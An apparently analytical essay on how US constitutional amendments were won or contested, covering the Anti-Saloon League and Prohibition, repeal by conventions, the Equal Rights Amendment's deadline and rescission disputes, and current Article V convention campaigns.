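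Howard Hyde Russell, a Congregational minister, founded the League in Ohio in 1893. Its slogan, according to The Christian Century's *Dry country*, was "The Church in Action Against the Saloon". Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011) reports that tens of thousands of churches gave it money, as did John D. Rockefeller, and that it employed lawyers, statisticians, publicists and researchers. Its own publishing company printed millions of pieces of literature. *Constitutional Choices*, by the political scientists Ley and Clayton, adds that it had offices in most states and tens of thousands of trained lecturers. The printing and research were fixed costs, and the churches reduced the cost of campaigning in each additional state.

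### Backing any candidate who voted dry

People who wanted to ban alcohol were known as "drys" and their opponents as "wets". An older group, the Prohibition Party, had run its own candidates for president since 1872 and won 2.2% of the vote in 1888. The League never ran candidates. It supported any candidate who would vote dry, regardless of his party or his own drinking, and campaigned against the rest.

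By switching sides, 3% of voters can change the result in a district that usually splits 52 to 48. Legislators in both parties therefore had a reason to vote dry even where most of their voters cared more about other issues. In Ohio, according to Humanities, the League targeted seventy legislators who opposed it and drove them all from office. In 1905 the League also helped defeat the governor, Myron Herrick.

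Telling church members how their representative voted makes him more answerable to them, so it isn't capture. But Humanities also describes rumours about opponents' finances and private investigators looking into their personal lives. Those methods are much closer to capture, because a legislator who gives in to them is protecting himself instead of following his voters.

### From dry counties to a national ban

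The League began with local option laws, which let the voters of a town or county close its saloons. It could win these votes in the countryside without first winning the cities, and by 1913 nearly half the area of the United States was dry.

Statewide bans came next. Beienburg's *Enactment of State Prohibition Laws, 1851-1924* lists only three dry states in 1906 (Maine, Kansas and North Dakota) and 26 or 27 when Congress proposed the amendment in December 1917. The count depends on whether New Mexico is included, because its legislature had authorised a vote on a ban but the vote was held the following year. Of the other 26 states, 17 had approved a ban by statewide vote and nine through the legislature alone.

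State bans were hard to enforce because breweries and distilleries in the Midwest shipped liquor into dry states by rail. Woodward-Burns (2025) argues in *Rail Liquor* that this pushed prohibitionists towards a national ban. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, and later the League, had first lobbied for laws against the trade from Congress, which passed them in 1890 and 1913. The League began its campaign for an amendment in November 1913. The Sixteenth Amendment, which the states had ratified that year, helped by allowing a national income tax. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 5* (2023), the new tax could replace the alcohol tax revenue that Washington would lose.

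In December 1914 the House voted 197 to 190 for a prohibition amendment, far short of the two-thirds required. The League then helped elect many dry candidates in 1916, but it expected its advantage to be temporary. Congress was due to reapportion House seats after the 1920 census, and the growing cities were mostly wet. Wayne Wheeler, one of the League's leaders, warned that "forty new wet Congressmen will come from the great wet centers".

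The Senate approved the amendment by 65 votes to 20 on 1 August 1917, and the House approved a revised version by 282 to 128 that December. The amendment needed 274 of the 410 votes cast in the House, so it would have failed if nine of its supporters had voted against it. Wheeler's forty new members would have been more than enough to stop it. Congress did not agree on a reapportionment after the 1920 census, so the League had more time than Wheeler thought.

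Some members of Congress did not judge Prohibition on its merits because the states still had to ratify it. The House Judiciary Committee declined to judge the merits and said that popular support obliged Congress to let the states decide. According to American Heritage's *Good-bye, Whiskey, Good-bye, Gin*, some wet members voted for the amendment because they were certain the states would never ratify it. Brown and Garlick found similar behavior in legislatures where each chamber trusts the other to check its bills. Requiring approval from an extra body can make the earlier ones less careful, which helps a faction that is ready to campaign at every stage.

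### Thirty-six legislatures in thirteen months

Congress sent the amendment to the states on 18 December 1917 and gave them seven years to ratify it. Mississippi ratified first, in January 1918, and fourteen more states followed that year. Another 23 ratified in the first sixteen days of January 1919. On 16 January, Nebraska became the 36th state to ratify, which was enough to adopt the amendment, and four other states ratified on the same day.

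The states ratified in a rush partly because most legislatures met only every second year, starting in January of odd-numbered years. The League could therefore approach many of them at once with the same literature, and each legislature knew how the earlier ones had voted. Schrad (2007) argues that this kind of feedback in American policymaking caused both the rush to Prohibition and the later rush to repeal it.

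Roberts (2001), in *Protecting the Public Welfare and Morals*, cites a 1930 count showing that more than 80% of the votes in the state legislatures were for ratification. New Jersey did not ratify until 1922, and only Connecticut and Rhode Island never did.

By January 1919, 32 states had their own bans on alcohol, so most legislators were voting for something that was already law in their state. The amendment needed only four more states and won fourteen.

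In many states the legislature also favored Prohibition more than the population did, because rural districts had more seats than their share of the population justified. Suppose half of a state's people live in cities with 25 of a chamber's 100 seats, and the other half live in rural districts with the remaining 75. Rural districts with 34% of the state's population can then fill 51 seats, and half of their voters, or 17% of the state's, can elect that majority. If all districts had equal populations, it would take slightly more than a quarter of the state's voters.

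Ley and Clayton say that the League's supporters saw their best chance in the 36 most rural states, exactly the number they needed. They quote the historian Daniel Okrent: "the more rural the state, the more arid the vote". But overrepresenting rural voters helps a campaign only if those voters agree with it. Connecticut and Rhode Island gave their small towns far more seats than their populations justified, and both states refused to ratify. A modern campaign would gain much less from uneven districts, because since 1964 the Supreme Court has required both chambers of a state legislature to have districts of roughly equal population.

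### Ohio's voters and *Hawke v. Smith*

Ohio's voters rejected a state ban in 1917 but approved one in November 1918. On the same day, they amended the state constitution so that citizens could demand a referendum whenever the legislature ratified a federal amendment. The legislature ratified the Eighteenth Amendment on 7 January 1919, opponents collected the signatures for a referendum, and Ohio voted on 4 November.

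Ohioans rejected ratification in 1919 by 500,450 votes to 499,971, a margin of 479, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Ratification of Eighteenth Amendment (Prohibition) of U.S. Constitution Referendum (1919)*. On the same day, they kept their own state's ban by 496,876 to 454,933, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Repeal State Alcohol Prohibition Initiative (1919)*. The number of dry votes was almost the same on both questions, but there were about 45,000 fewer wet votes on the state ban. The difference between the two results therefore probably came from wet voters who cared only about the national question or were content to leave the state ban in place, rather than from dry voters who objected to a national ban.

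George Hawke, an Ohio citizen, had already sued to stop the state from holding the referendum. The Ohio Supreme Court ruled against him in *Hawke v. Smith* (1919), reasoning that "legislature" in Article V means whatever lawmaking procedure a state has when it votes on ratification, which in Ohio included referendums.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision on 1 June 1920. Justice William Day argued that the framers used "legislature" to mean the representative body that makes a state's laws, and that they said so plainly when they wanted the people to act directly, as in elections to the House. He also argued that a state ratifying an amendment isn't making a law but only giving its assent, under a power that comes from the federal Constitution, so the state constitution can't add a condition. Four years earlier the Court had let Ohio hold a referendum on its congressional districts,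 but Day distinguished that case because drawing districts involves making a law.

Prohibition didn't depend on Ohio's ratification, because 45 other states eventually ratified. The Court applied the same rule to women's suffrage that day in *Hawke v. Smith (No. 2)* (1920). Ohio mattered more there, because the Nineteenth Amendment had 35 ratifications, including Ohio's, and needed 36. Wheeler also had an interest in the rule, and the Court accepted a brief from him in the suffrage case.

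Legislatures and voters also disagreed outside Ohio. Beienburg lists five states whose voters had failed to approve a state ban in the three years before the legislature ratified. The ratification dates are from *State Dates*, a list on a prohibitionist website.

| State | Popular vote on a state ban | Legislature ratified |
|---|---|---|
| California | Rejected, 1916 | 13 January 1919 |
| Vermont | Narrowly rejected, 1916 | 29 January 1919 |
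| Iowa | Rejected by about 1,000 votes, 1917 | 15 January 1919 |
| Missouri | Rejected, 1918 | 16 January 1919 |
| Minnesota | Won a majority on the question but not of all ballots cast, 1918 | 17 January 1919 |

If voters in all five states and Ohio had been able to overturn ratification, the amendment would still have had forty states. Voters in some of these states also changed their minds. Missouri's approved a ban in 1920, and California's upheld an enforcement law in 1922 after rejecting one in 1920. The legislatures supported Prohibition more than their voters did, but in most of these states the difference was small.

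### Why so many legislatures agreed

The case that Prohibition simply had majority support is fairly strong. By the time Nebraska ratified the amendment, voters in 23 states had approved statewide bans, several of them more than once. But the amendment needed 36 states, and those votes excluded most women and, in the South, most Black citizens.

Humanities argues that the amendment would probably have failed if the United States had not entered the First World War in April 1917. The League told the public that brewing wasted grain and coal, and one dry publication called Pabst, Schlitz, Blatz and Miller the worst of the country's German enemies. Opponents kept quiet for fear of seeming disloyal. The war could easily have decided the House vote, which nine members could have reversed. It can't explain the earlier progress, though, because 23 states were dry by the end of 1916 and voters elected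 the dry Congress before the country was at war.

Ley and Clayton emphasise the parties instead. Prohibition divided both parties' voters, and neither party endorsed the amendment in its platform. In the House, Democrats voted for it 141 to 64 and Republicans 137 to 62. Ley and Clayton think that party leaders used the amendment process to avoid having to deal with a divisive question themselves. Because neither party took a position, competition between them did little to check the League, which could win over legislators from both.

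Statistical studies have not settled how much the League's pressure mattered. Roberts reviews one by Hersch and Netter, who found that states with a larger share of Protestants adopted bans earlier. They treated the Protestant share as a measure of the strength of prohibitionist interest groups, but it could equally measure what the public wanted, since the League recruited from Protestant churches. Munger and Schaller, whose study Roberts also discusses, argue that many voters supported Prohibition in public while opposing it in private, so organised groups, including industrialists who wanted sober workers, faced little open opposition.

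The amendment's wording also made it easier to ratify. It banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and Congress decided what the term covered only after the states had ratified. The Volstead Act of October 1919 set the limit at 0.5% alcohol, which extended the ban to beer and light wine and surprised many of the amendment's supporters.

On this evidence, the League had real majorities in perhaps half the country, and it used pressure, uneven districts and the war to turn them into almost unanimous ratification. It didn't capture most of the 46 legislatures. A faction with AI systems but no such following would start from a much weaker position. Still, the League shows that a campaign can win many separate legislatures without controlling any of them, as long as its demand is narrow and it will work with either party.

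### Repeal through conventions

Ratifying Prohibition had taken 36 states, but blocking its repeal would take only thirteen, and the rural legislatures that had ratified the Eighteenth Amendment were still in place. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, supported by wealthy opponents such as Pierre du Pont, had also seen an amendment on child labour stall in the state legislatures, so it looked for a way round them.

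The association first tried the courts. In *United States v. Sprague* (1931), lawyers argued that the Eighteenth Amendment was invalid because it took away individual rights, and that only conventions, as representatives of the people, could agree to this. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument, holding that Article V leaves the choice between legislatures and conventions entirely to Congress. The association lost the case but could now ask Congress to choose conventions for repeal. In 1932 both parties' platforms supported that method, although the Republicans wanted a new amendment letting states decide for themselves instead of outright repeal.

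Congress proposed the Twenty-first Amendment on 20 February 1933 and sent it to state conventions. In most states, voters chose between candidates pledged for or against repeal, so the election was close to a referendum. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Hawke v. Smith* that a state could not add a referendum to ratification by its legislature. Time reported that year that the first ten states to vote all favoured repeal. The 36th state ratified on 5 December, less than ten months after Congress proposed the amendment.

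According to Annenberg Classroom, supporters of repeal chose state conventions for speed, because they did not want to wait for legislatures to meet. *Democracy at Rest*, by Schaller, used county results from the elections of delegates to show that the choice was also strategic. Conventions gave repeal more legitimacy, improved its chances, and spared state legislators a recorded vote. Legislators probably feared the organised drys in their own districts. *State Dates* claims instead that they were afraid to vote for repeal because Prohibition was still popular, but this is hard to reconcile with voters electing mostly delegates who favoured repeal.

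It is harder to say whether the legislatures would have blocked repeal. Opinion had changed a lot by 1933, and the Depression had made the lost tax revenue more painful. But Beienburg's list suggests that voters turned against Prohibition before their representatives did. Nine states repealed their own enforcement laws in 1932, eight of them by popular vote.

Congress still depended on the legislatures, because it left each state to organise its own convention. Some states, including Mississippi, Georgia and Kansas, never held one. North Carolina's voters refused to call a convention, and South Carolina's convention rejected repeal. Congress could have set the rules itself, but *Constitutional Choices* (2018), the published version of Ley and Clayton's paper, argues that leaving them to the states helped the Democrats hold their northern and southern wings together. Southern politicians could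 accept repeal more easily if their own states controlled the procedure.

Congress can therefore choose who ratifies after seeing which bodies are likely to agree. Tsebelis's theory implies that this makes amendment easier, because a proposal fails only if both kinds of body would refuse it. In 1933 Congress's choice of conventions probably brought the result closer to what voters wanted. But a faction that had already won two-thirds of both houses could use the same power. It could choose legislatures if it had influence over party leaders, or conventions, whose delegates meet once and never face re-election, if it was better at swaying voters in one short campaign.

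## The Equal Rights Amendment: deadlines, withdrawn votes and late votes

Choosing who ratifies an amendment can settle its fate, and so can deciding which ratifications count. By January 2020, 38 states had voted to ratify the Equal Rights Amendment (ERA), the number Article V requires, but the government doesn't publish the amendment as part of the Constitution. Three of the 38 voted decades after Congress's deadline, and six others later withdrew their ratifications or declared that they had lapsed.

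### The sequence of votes

The ERA would stop the federal government and the states from denying anyone equal rights under the law because of sex. Supporters first brought a version to Congress in 1923. The House passed the current text in October 1971 by 354 votes to 24, and the Senate passed it on 22 March 1972 by 84 to 8. Congress gave the states seven years to ratify. It put this limit in the resolving clause, which submits the amendment to the states, and not in the amendment itself.

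Twenty-two states ratified the amendment in 1972 and thirteen more between 1973 and 1977, which left it three states short (Our Town Downtown, *Virginia Maloney & Other City Council Pols Rally for ERA*). According to *The Equal Rights Amendment*, a Congressional Research Service report (Shimabukuro, 2023), Representative Elizabeth Holtzman proposed extending the deadline in October 1977, calling the extension an "insurance policy" against an arbitrary end to the debate. The House approved it in 1978 by 233 votes to 189 and the Senate by 60 to 36. That moved the deadline from 22 March 1979 to 30 June 1982, but no state ratified in the extra time.

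Five legislatures had meanwhile voted to rescind, or withdraw, their earlier ratifications: Nebraska (1973), Tennessee (1974), Idaho (1977), Kentucky (1978) and South Dakota (1979). Kentucky's lieutenant governor, in charge while the governor was away, vetoed her state's withdrawal, although Article V gives governors no part in ratification.

The campaign seemed to be over until 1992, when the Twenty-seventh Amendment became law 203 years after Congress proposed it. *EQUAL MEANS EQUAL Appeals Federal Court Ruling in Landmark Constitutional Equality Case* (Marshall, 2026), written for a group that campaigns for the ERA, traces the campaign's revival to that event. Supporters reasoned that if votes from the 1790s still counted, so did the 35 from the 1970s, and they needed only three more. Three law students published the legal argument in 1997. Nevada ratified in 2017, Illinois in 2018 and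 Virginia on 27 January 2020. North Dakota, which had ratified in 1975, voted in 2021 to treat its ratification as lapsed.

The number of valid ratifications depends on whether the deadline binds the states and whether they may withdraw.

| | Withdrawals don't count | Withdrawals count |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline binds | 35 | 30 |
| The deadline doesn't bind | 38 | 32 |

Only one of the four combinations reaches 38 ratifications. If each ratification also expired after seven years, three would have counted in January 2020.

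### How opponents held fifteen states

In June 1982 fifteen states had not ratified the amendment, two more than opponents needed to block it. Nine were in the former Confederacy, and the others were Arizona, Illinois, Missouri, Nevada, Oklahoma and Utah. The best-known opponent was Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist from Illinois who founded STOP ERA in 1972. She argued that the amendment would expose women to the military draft and abolish laws that protected wives and mothers. Supporters had won over almost all of Congress, but that helped them little in state legislatures where some members feared losing voters over these questions.

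Opponents could block ratification in a state by defeating the amendment in just one chamber of its legislature. North Carolina's House voted to ratify in 1977 by 61 to 55, but its Senate rejected the amendment by 26 to 24. Florida's House approved it more than once, but its Senate never did, voting it down for the last time in June 1982 by 22 to 16.

In Illinois, opponents could block ratification with less than half of one chamber. The 1970 state constitution required three-fifths of the members of each chamber to ratify a federal amendment. Supporters challenged this in *Dyer v. Blair* (1975), and a federal court agreed that a state constitution could not impose the requirement, for the same reason that Ohio could not impose a referendum. But the court also held that each chamber could choose its own threshold, and both kept three-fifths. The House had 177 members, so ratification took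 107 votes instead of 89, and 71 members could block it. The House voted 102 to 71 in favour in 1980 and 103 to 72 in June 1982, so the amendment failed both times.

Illinois's vote would have brought the total only to 36, and the other fourteen states could still have blocked the amendment. The rule probably had a larger effect on where supporters spent their time and money, since they kept returning to a state where they already had a majority in the House. In 1980 one volunteer offered a House member $1,000 for his campaign in return for his vote, and a jury convicted her of bribery. When Illinois finally ratified in 2018, the amendment needed 71 of the House's 118 votes and got 72.

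The deadline helped the opponents more than the Illinois rule did. By January 2020 only twelve states had never ratified, one fewer than the opponents needed to block the amendment. If there had been no deadline and no valid withdrawals, their blocking minority would have failed after 48 years. The deadline meant they had to hold it for only ten years, or seven without the extension.

### Whether Congress may set or extend a deadline

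Article V doesn't mention deadlines. The main authority for them is *Dillon v. Gloss* (1921), in which a man arrested for transporting liquor argued that the Eighteenth Amendment was void because Congress had limited ratification to seven years. The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that proposal and ratification are steps in a single process, that ratifications should reflect what people across the country want at about the same time, and that Congress may therefore set a reasonable limit as part of its power to choose how the states ratify.

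*Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants Equal Means Equal/Heroica Foundation, and Jacqueline Fenore* (Murphy, 2026) disputes Congress's power to set ratification deadlines on two grounds. First, it argues that Article V lets Congress only propose an amendment and choose between two ways of ratifying it, so a power to set deadlines would tip the balance between Congress and the states towards Congress. Second, it argues that the Court's remarks on deadlines in *Dillon* are dictum, a statement that wasn't necessary to decide the case and so doesn't bind later courts. The second ground looks weak as it stands, because the defendant had asked the Court to strike down the Eighteenth Amendment over its deadline. But the states had ratified that amendment in thirteen months, so the Court didn't have to decide what happens to a late ratification.

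Vikram Valame (2026), a young man who challenged the male-only draft registration law, points out in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that Article V lets Congress choose the ratification method for every amendment, including any that a convention proposes at the states' request. He warns that if this choice includes a power to set deadlines, Congress could give a convention's proposals only a few weeks and so defeat the route that the framers added to get around Congress. *Dillon* partly answers this, since it allows only a reasonable period, but a court would have to be willing to enforce that limit.

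Supporters also argue that the ERA's deadline doesn't bind the states because it isn't in the amendment. The legislatures ratified the text, Murphy says, and words in a preamble have no legal force. The Eighteenth, Twentieth, Twenty-first and Twenty-second Amendments contain their own deadlines. Congress moved the deadline to the resolving clause with the Twenty-third, in 1960. In *Illinois v. Ferriero* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington was not persuaded by the argument that a deadline there isn't binding. Congress has always used the resolving clause to say whether legislatures or conventions will ratify, and nobody claims that this instruction is void.

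The 1978 extension raises a separate problem because it passed with 55% of the votes in the House and 62.5% in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to propose an amendment. Its defenders argued that a simple majority could change the deadline because it was a procedural detail outside the amendment. Critics replied that states had ratified on the understanding that the offer lasted seven years. South Dakota resolved in 1979 that its ratification would lapse on the original date. A federal judge agreed with the critics in *Idaho v. Freeman* (1981) and ruled the extension void. The Supreme Court suspended his ruling, and once the extended deadline had also passed, it set the ruling aside because there was nothing left to decide. The ruling is therefore not a precedent, though it is evidence of how one judge reasoned.

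The extension now matters mainly as an argument for changing the deadline again. The Nevada and Illinois resolutions cited it as proof that Congress can alter a limit in a resolving clause. But the extension also suggests that the deadline was binding, since Congress would otherwise have had no reason to extend it. The House has twice voted to remove the deadline and recognise the ERA. In April 2023 a similar measure won 51 votes in the Senate but needed 60 to proceed. *Launching the Drive for the Equal Rights Amendment*, an article in Our Town Downtown by the former congresswoman Carolyn Maloney, reported 219 sponsors for the latest House version, just over half the chamber.

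The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, concluded in January 2020, three weeks before Virginia's vote, that Congress had validly set the deadline, that the ERA had expired, and that Congress would have to propose it again. In January 2022 the office wrote that its first opinion, which it did not withdraw, was no obstacle to action by Congress or a decision by the courts. The difference matters to anyone relying on the states as a safeguard, because if a simple majority in Congress can lift a deadline long after it has passed, a failed amendment can become law without any state voting again.

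### Whether a state may take back its vote

Article V doesn't mention withdrawal either. Those who think a ratification is final argue that the Constitution gives a legislature the power to ratify but not to undo a ratification, so a legislature that ratifies has used up its power. Madison took a similar view in July 1788, when he told Hamilton that New York could not join the Union while reserving a right to leave. The American Bar Association also rejects rescission, according to Our Town Downtown, and Murphy's brief cites the events of 1868 to support the same position.

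Ohio and New Jersey withdrew their ratifications of the Fourteenth Amendment, but Secretary of State Seward ultimately counted both. On 20 July he certified that the amendment was valid if those two ratifications still stood. Congress declared the next day that the amendment was part of the Constitution and listed both states among those that had ratified it. Seward then certified it without conditions.

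Congress's 1868 vote may not settle whether a state can withdraw its ratification. Georgia ratified on the day of the vote, so by the time Seward issued his final certificate, the required 28 states had ratified without Ohio and New Jersey, and the withdrawals no longer affected the outcome. New York's withdrawal of its ratification of the Fifteenth Amendment in 1870 made no difference either, since enough other states had ratified. The 1868 vote is also an odd model for respecting a legislature's decision, because several of the ratifications Congress counted came from states under military rule.

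The judge in *Idaho v. Freeman* thought that a state could rescind its ratification until three-fourths of the states had ratified. He reasoned that if ratification is meant to show that the country agrees at about the same time, a legislature's latest vote is better evidence than one it has repudiated. Another argument for allowing this is that if a state can ratify an amendment it once rejected, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be able to rescind a ratification. Kansas rejected an amendment on child labour in 1925 and ratified it in 1937, and in *Coleman v. Miller* (1939) the Supreme Court let the ratification stand, leaving it to Congress to decide what the earlier rejection meant.

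Whether states may rescind a ratification greatly affects how much protection many bodies provide. If ratification is permanent, a campaign can win Nebraska during a brief wave of enthusiasm, lose its support a year later and keep the vote. If states may withdraw, the campaign needs 38 legislatures that still agree when the last one votes. Allowing withdrawal would have reduced the number of states in favour of the ERA by five before the first deadline. But it would also help a faction trying to block an amendment, which could target states that had already ratified as well as those that hadn't.

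### Whether old votes expire

The Court in *Dillon* thought that ratifications should be roughly contemporary even when Congress sets no limit. It called the idea that the states could still finish ratifying amendments proposed in 1789, 1810 and 1861 "quite untenable".

One of the two amendments from 1789 became the Twenty-seventh. Madison had proposed it to stop members of Congress from raising their own pay before the voters could respond. Only a handful of states ratified it at the time, and by 1982 fewer than ten had. That year Gregory Watson, a student at the University of Texas, found it while looking for a paper topic. His paper argued that the amendment was still pending, and it received a C. He then began writing to state legislators, spending about $6,000 of his own money. About thirty legislatures ratified the amendment over the next decade, and Michigan's vote in May 1992 brought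 the total to the required 38.

Few campaigns have reached so many legislatures for so little money. Watson's demand was narrow, and the same letter worked in every state. Hardly any legislator wanted to defend congressional pay rises, so in the bidding model he had no opponent.

In May 1992 the Justice Department advised that the Twenty-seventh Amendment was valid because Article V contains no time limit, and the Archivist certified it. Two days later the House accepted it by 414 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. Those votes greatly weaken the idea that ratifications expire by themselves. They help the ERA less than its supporters suggest, because Congress set no deadline when it proposed the Twenty-seventh Amendment in 1789. Most of that amendment's ratifications were also less than ten years old, so the country did agree on it at about the same time. By contrast, the ERA's 36th ratification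 came forty years after its 35th.

*Coleman* offers a different answer, that courts shouldn't decide. The case concerned the child labour amendment, which had no deadline and was thirteen years old when Kansas ratified it. According to Shimabukuro, the Court thought Congress should decide whether too much time had passed, because the answer depended on political, social and economic conditions that judges are poorly placed to assess. On this view, the Congress in office when the 38th state ratifies can decide whether the first state's vote is too old, and its members may dislike the amendment.

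### The courts and the Archives since 2020

After Virginia voted, supporters sued to make the Archivist, who heads the National Archives, publish the amendment. Most of the cases ended without a ruling on whether the ERA was valid. The federal appeals court in Boston, the First Circuit, held in June 2021 that Equal Means Equal and its fellow plaintiffs had no standing, meaning they had not shown an injury a court could remedy. The Christian Post's *Equal Rights Amendment proponents vow to continue legal fight* quotes the judge who wrote the decision as calling the constitutional questions "significant".

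Virginia, Nevada and Illinois also lost in court. In March 2021, a district court in Washington dismissed their case for lack of standing, adding that their ratifications had come too late in any event. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Illinois v. Ferriero* in 2023, but said only that the states had not "clearly and indisputably" shown that they were right. Courts apply that demanding test when someone asks them to order an official to act, so failing it does not mean that the states' argument was wrong.

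In December 2024, supporters asked the Archivist, Colleen Shogan, to publish the ERA. She and her deputy refused. Shogan and Bosanko (2024) said in *Statement on the Equal Rights Amendment Ratification Process* that Justice Department opinions and court decisions had upheld the deadline, so they could not legally publish the amendment. This somewhat overstated both the 2022 opinion and the 2023 ruling. On 17 January 2025, three days before the end of his term, President Biden announced that he believed the ERA had met every requirement to become the Twenty-eighth Amendment. He didn't ask the Archivist to certify it, as Bomboy (2026) notes in *Lawsuits argue Equal Rights Amendment is valid constitutional amendment*. Presidents have no role in amending the Constitution, so the announcement had no legal effect.

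Supporters have since brought the question to court by challenging draft registration. A person whom the registration law treats differently because of sex has a better claim to standing than a state that wants a document published. Valame said he had lost a federal internship because he hadn't registered. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against him in November 2025. The Supreme Court's docket for his case, *No. 25-1259* (2026), records that the justices declined to hear it on 22 June 2026, which doesn't mean they endorsed the ruling.

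In *Equal Means Equal v. Trump*, a young woman whom the Selective Service had refused to register made the same claim. Judge William Young dismissed the ERA claim at a hearing in Boston on 24 March 2026 and the rest of the case on 21 April, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Means Equal v. Trump*. He accepted that the woman had standing but held that a 1981 Supreme Court decision protected the male-only draft. The plaintiffs appealed to the First Circuit and filed their opening brief on 3 August.

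### Who certifies

Federal law requires the Archivist to publish an amendment "forthwith", with a certificate listing the states that ratified it, on receiving official notice that the states have adopted it under the Constitution's rules. Before 1950 this was the Secretary of State's job. The defendant's second argument in *Dillon* was that Prohibition took effect a year after the Secretary of State's certificate, which would have made his arrest too early. The Court counted the year from the day the 36th state ratified, so *Dillon* is also the authority for treating the certificate as mere notice. The district court in Washington, D.C., relied on this principle in 2021 when it called publication and certification "formalities with no legal effect".

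Certification still has practical force, because it decides who has to go to court. If the Archivist refuses to publish an amendment, its supporters must find a plaintiff with standing and persuade judges to recognise a text that isn't in the official Constitution. If the Archivist publishes it, opponents face the precedent of *Leser v. Garnett* (1922), in which critics of the women's suffrage amendment claimed that two legislatures had broken their own rules when they ratified it. The Supreme Court held that the states' official notices bound the Secretary of State, and that his certificate bound the courts. The same rule would benefit a faction that had won a legislature by deception, since judges would not examine how the certified vote was obtained.

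Judges have also given the missing certificate some weight. The Ninth Circuit rejected Valame's claim about the ERA because the states had missed the deadline and because the Archivist "did not publish or certify" the amendment. The second reason would be irrelevant if certification were only a formality, but the court didn't explain why it included that reason.

The office has little protection from the president. The law requires him to choose an Archivist for professional qualifications and without regard to party, but he can dismiss one as long as he tells Congress why. President Trump dismissed Shogan in February 2025. *Marco Rubio drops one of his job titles* (Fayaz, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio then served as acting Archivist for nearly a year before passing the duties to James Byron, a White House choice who also led the Richard Nixon Foundation. Trump nominated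 Bradford Wilson, a scholar of American political thought, on 2 March 2026, and the Senate confirmed him on 7 August, according to the National Archives' *Bradford P. Wilson Confirmed by U.S. Senate as 12th Archivist* (2026). Nothing suggests that Shogan's dismissal was related to the ERA, which she had refused to publish and which the administration also regards as expired, but it left one of the president's closest political colleagues with the power to certify an amendment for most of a year.

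A president could also get the legal advice changed, because the Archivist follows the Office of Legal Counsel and the president appoints its head. An agreement that ended an earlier lawsuit provides one safeguard, for the ERA alone. If the Justice Department decides that the Archivist may publish the amendment, the Archives must wait 45 days before doing so, which gives opponents time to sue.

Capturing the Archivist's office would usually do little for a faction, because the Archivist can't invent a ratification without a certified copy from the state, and anyone can check what a legislature did. It would help when the votes exist but people disagree about whether they count, as they have with the ERA since 2020. Congress may have even more power in such a dispute. It settled the count in 1868, it voted on the Twenty-seventh Amendment in 1992, and *Coleman* suggests that courts would defer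 to it. If so, 218 representatives and the 60 senators needed to end debate could decide whether 38 old state votes amount to a ratification. Those 278 people would be judging the votes of at least about 2,430 state legislators.

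## State campaigns for a convention to propose amendments

Disputes over which votes count also affect the states' own route to an amendment, a convention that Congress must call once 34 state legislatures apply for one. No campaign has completed this route. Seventeen legislatures can prevent a convention by never applying, and any amendment a convention proposed would still need ratification by 38 states.

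Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 85* that the words "shall call" were "peremptory" and left Congress no discretion. But someone must still decide whether 34 valid applications exist, and Article V has no rules for counting them.

### Near misses

Two campaigns have come within two states of the threshold since 1960. The first aimed to undo the Supreme Court's 1964 ruling that state legislative districts must have roughly equal populations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Article V Convention to Propose Constitutional Amendments*, 33 states applied between 1964 and 1969. The campaign faded after its leading advocate, Senator Everett Dirksen, died. The second, for a federal balanced-budget amendment, won 32 applications between 1975 and 1983 and then stalled. Between 1988 and 2010, seventeen legislatures rescinded earlier applications.

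Neither campaign got its amendment, but some supporters of a convention think that coming close to the required number of applications can be enough to make Congress act. By 1911, 29 states had applied for a convention on electing US senators directly, two short of the number then required, according to Natelson's *Counting to Two Thirds* (2018). Congress proposed the Seventeenth Amendment in 1912. In *Testimony in Support of HCR 5001*, Chamblee (2025) told a Kansas House committee that Congress will act first once it sees the states uniting. Idaho state senator Doug Ricks argued in March 2026 that his state's proposed application was meant to threaten a convention, not to hold one, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho Senate committee rejects call to amend U.S. Constitution through convention* (2026). The threat has worked less well since 1911. In 1982, near the height of the balanced-budget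 campaign, the Senate approved an amendment, but it failed in the House.

### Four campaigns in late 2026

Guldenschuh (2025) tracks the current campaigns in *Article V Convention Legislative Progress Report*. The table adds the applications that legislatures have adopted since his June 2025 count.

| Subject | Main organiser | States | Gained in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced budget | Balanced Budget Amendment Task Force | 28 | South Carolina |
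| Limits on the federal government | Convention of States Action | 20 | Kansas |
| Term limits for Congress | U.S. Term Limits | 14 | Indiana, South Carolina, South Dakota, Kansas, Arizona |
| Campaign finance | Wolf-PAC | 3 | None |

The term-limits campaign is the only one growing quickly. It had six states in February 2024, according to Chamblee (2024), and Arizona became the fourteenth in April 2026, according to Unleash Prosperity's *Term Limits on Congress Take a Leap Forward* (2026). The balanced-budget campaign had 27 states in Guldenschuh's reports of March 2024 and June 2025, and South Carolina became the 28th in January 2026. Idaho would have been the 29th, but a Senate committee rejected its application by 5 votes to 4. Wolf-PAC had five states in 2017, but Illinois and New Jersey later rescinded their applications.

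Mark Meckler, a Tea Party activist, leads Convention of States Action, and Howie Rich, a property investor, runs U.S. Term Limits. Neither nonprofit has to name its donors, so outsiders know little about who funds them. Wolf-PAC, founded by the online broadcaster Cenk Uygur, wants to undo *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that let companies and unions spend without limit on election advertising. The Balanced Budget Amendment Task Force inherited many of its applications from the campaign of the 1970s and 1980s.

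Adding the four campaigns' totals overstates their support, because every state that has applied for the Convention of States or for term limits has also applied for a balanced-budget convention. Those three campaigns cover only 28 states. California, Rhode Island and Vermont, which have applied for a convention on campaign finance, bring the number to 31.

States are divided largely along party lines. Guldenschuh lists eleven states that have rescinded applications since 2014, most recently Connecticut and Washington in 2025, and Democrats control the legislatures of all eleven. Republicans control most of the 28 states that have applied for a balanced-budget convention, but they held only 22 legislatures after the elections of November 2026. Legislatures that changed hands may now rescind their applications, so the balanced-budget campaign could lose states faster than it gains the six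 more it needs.

### Why the totals differ

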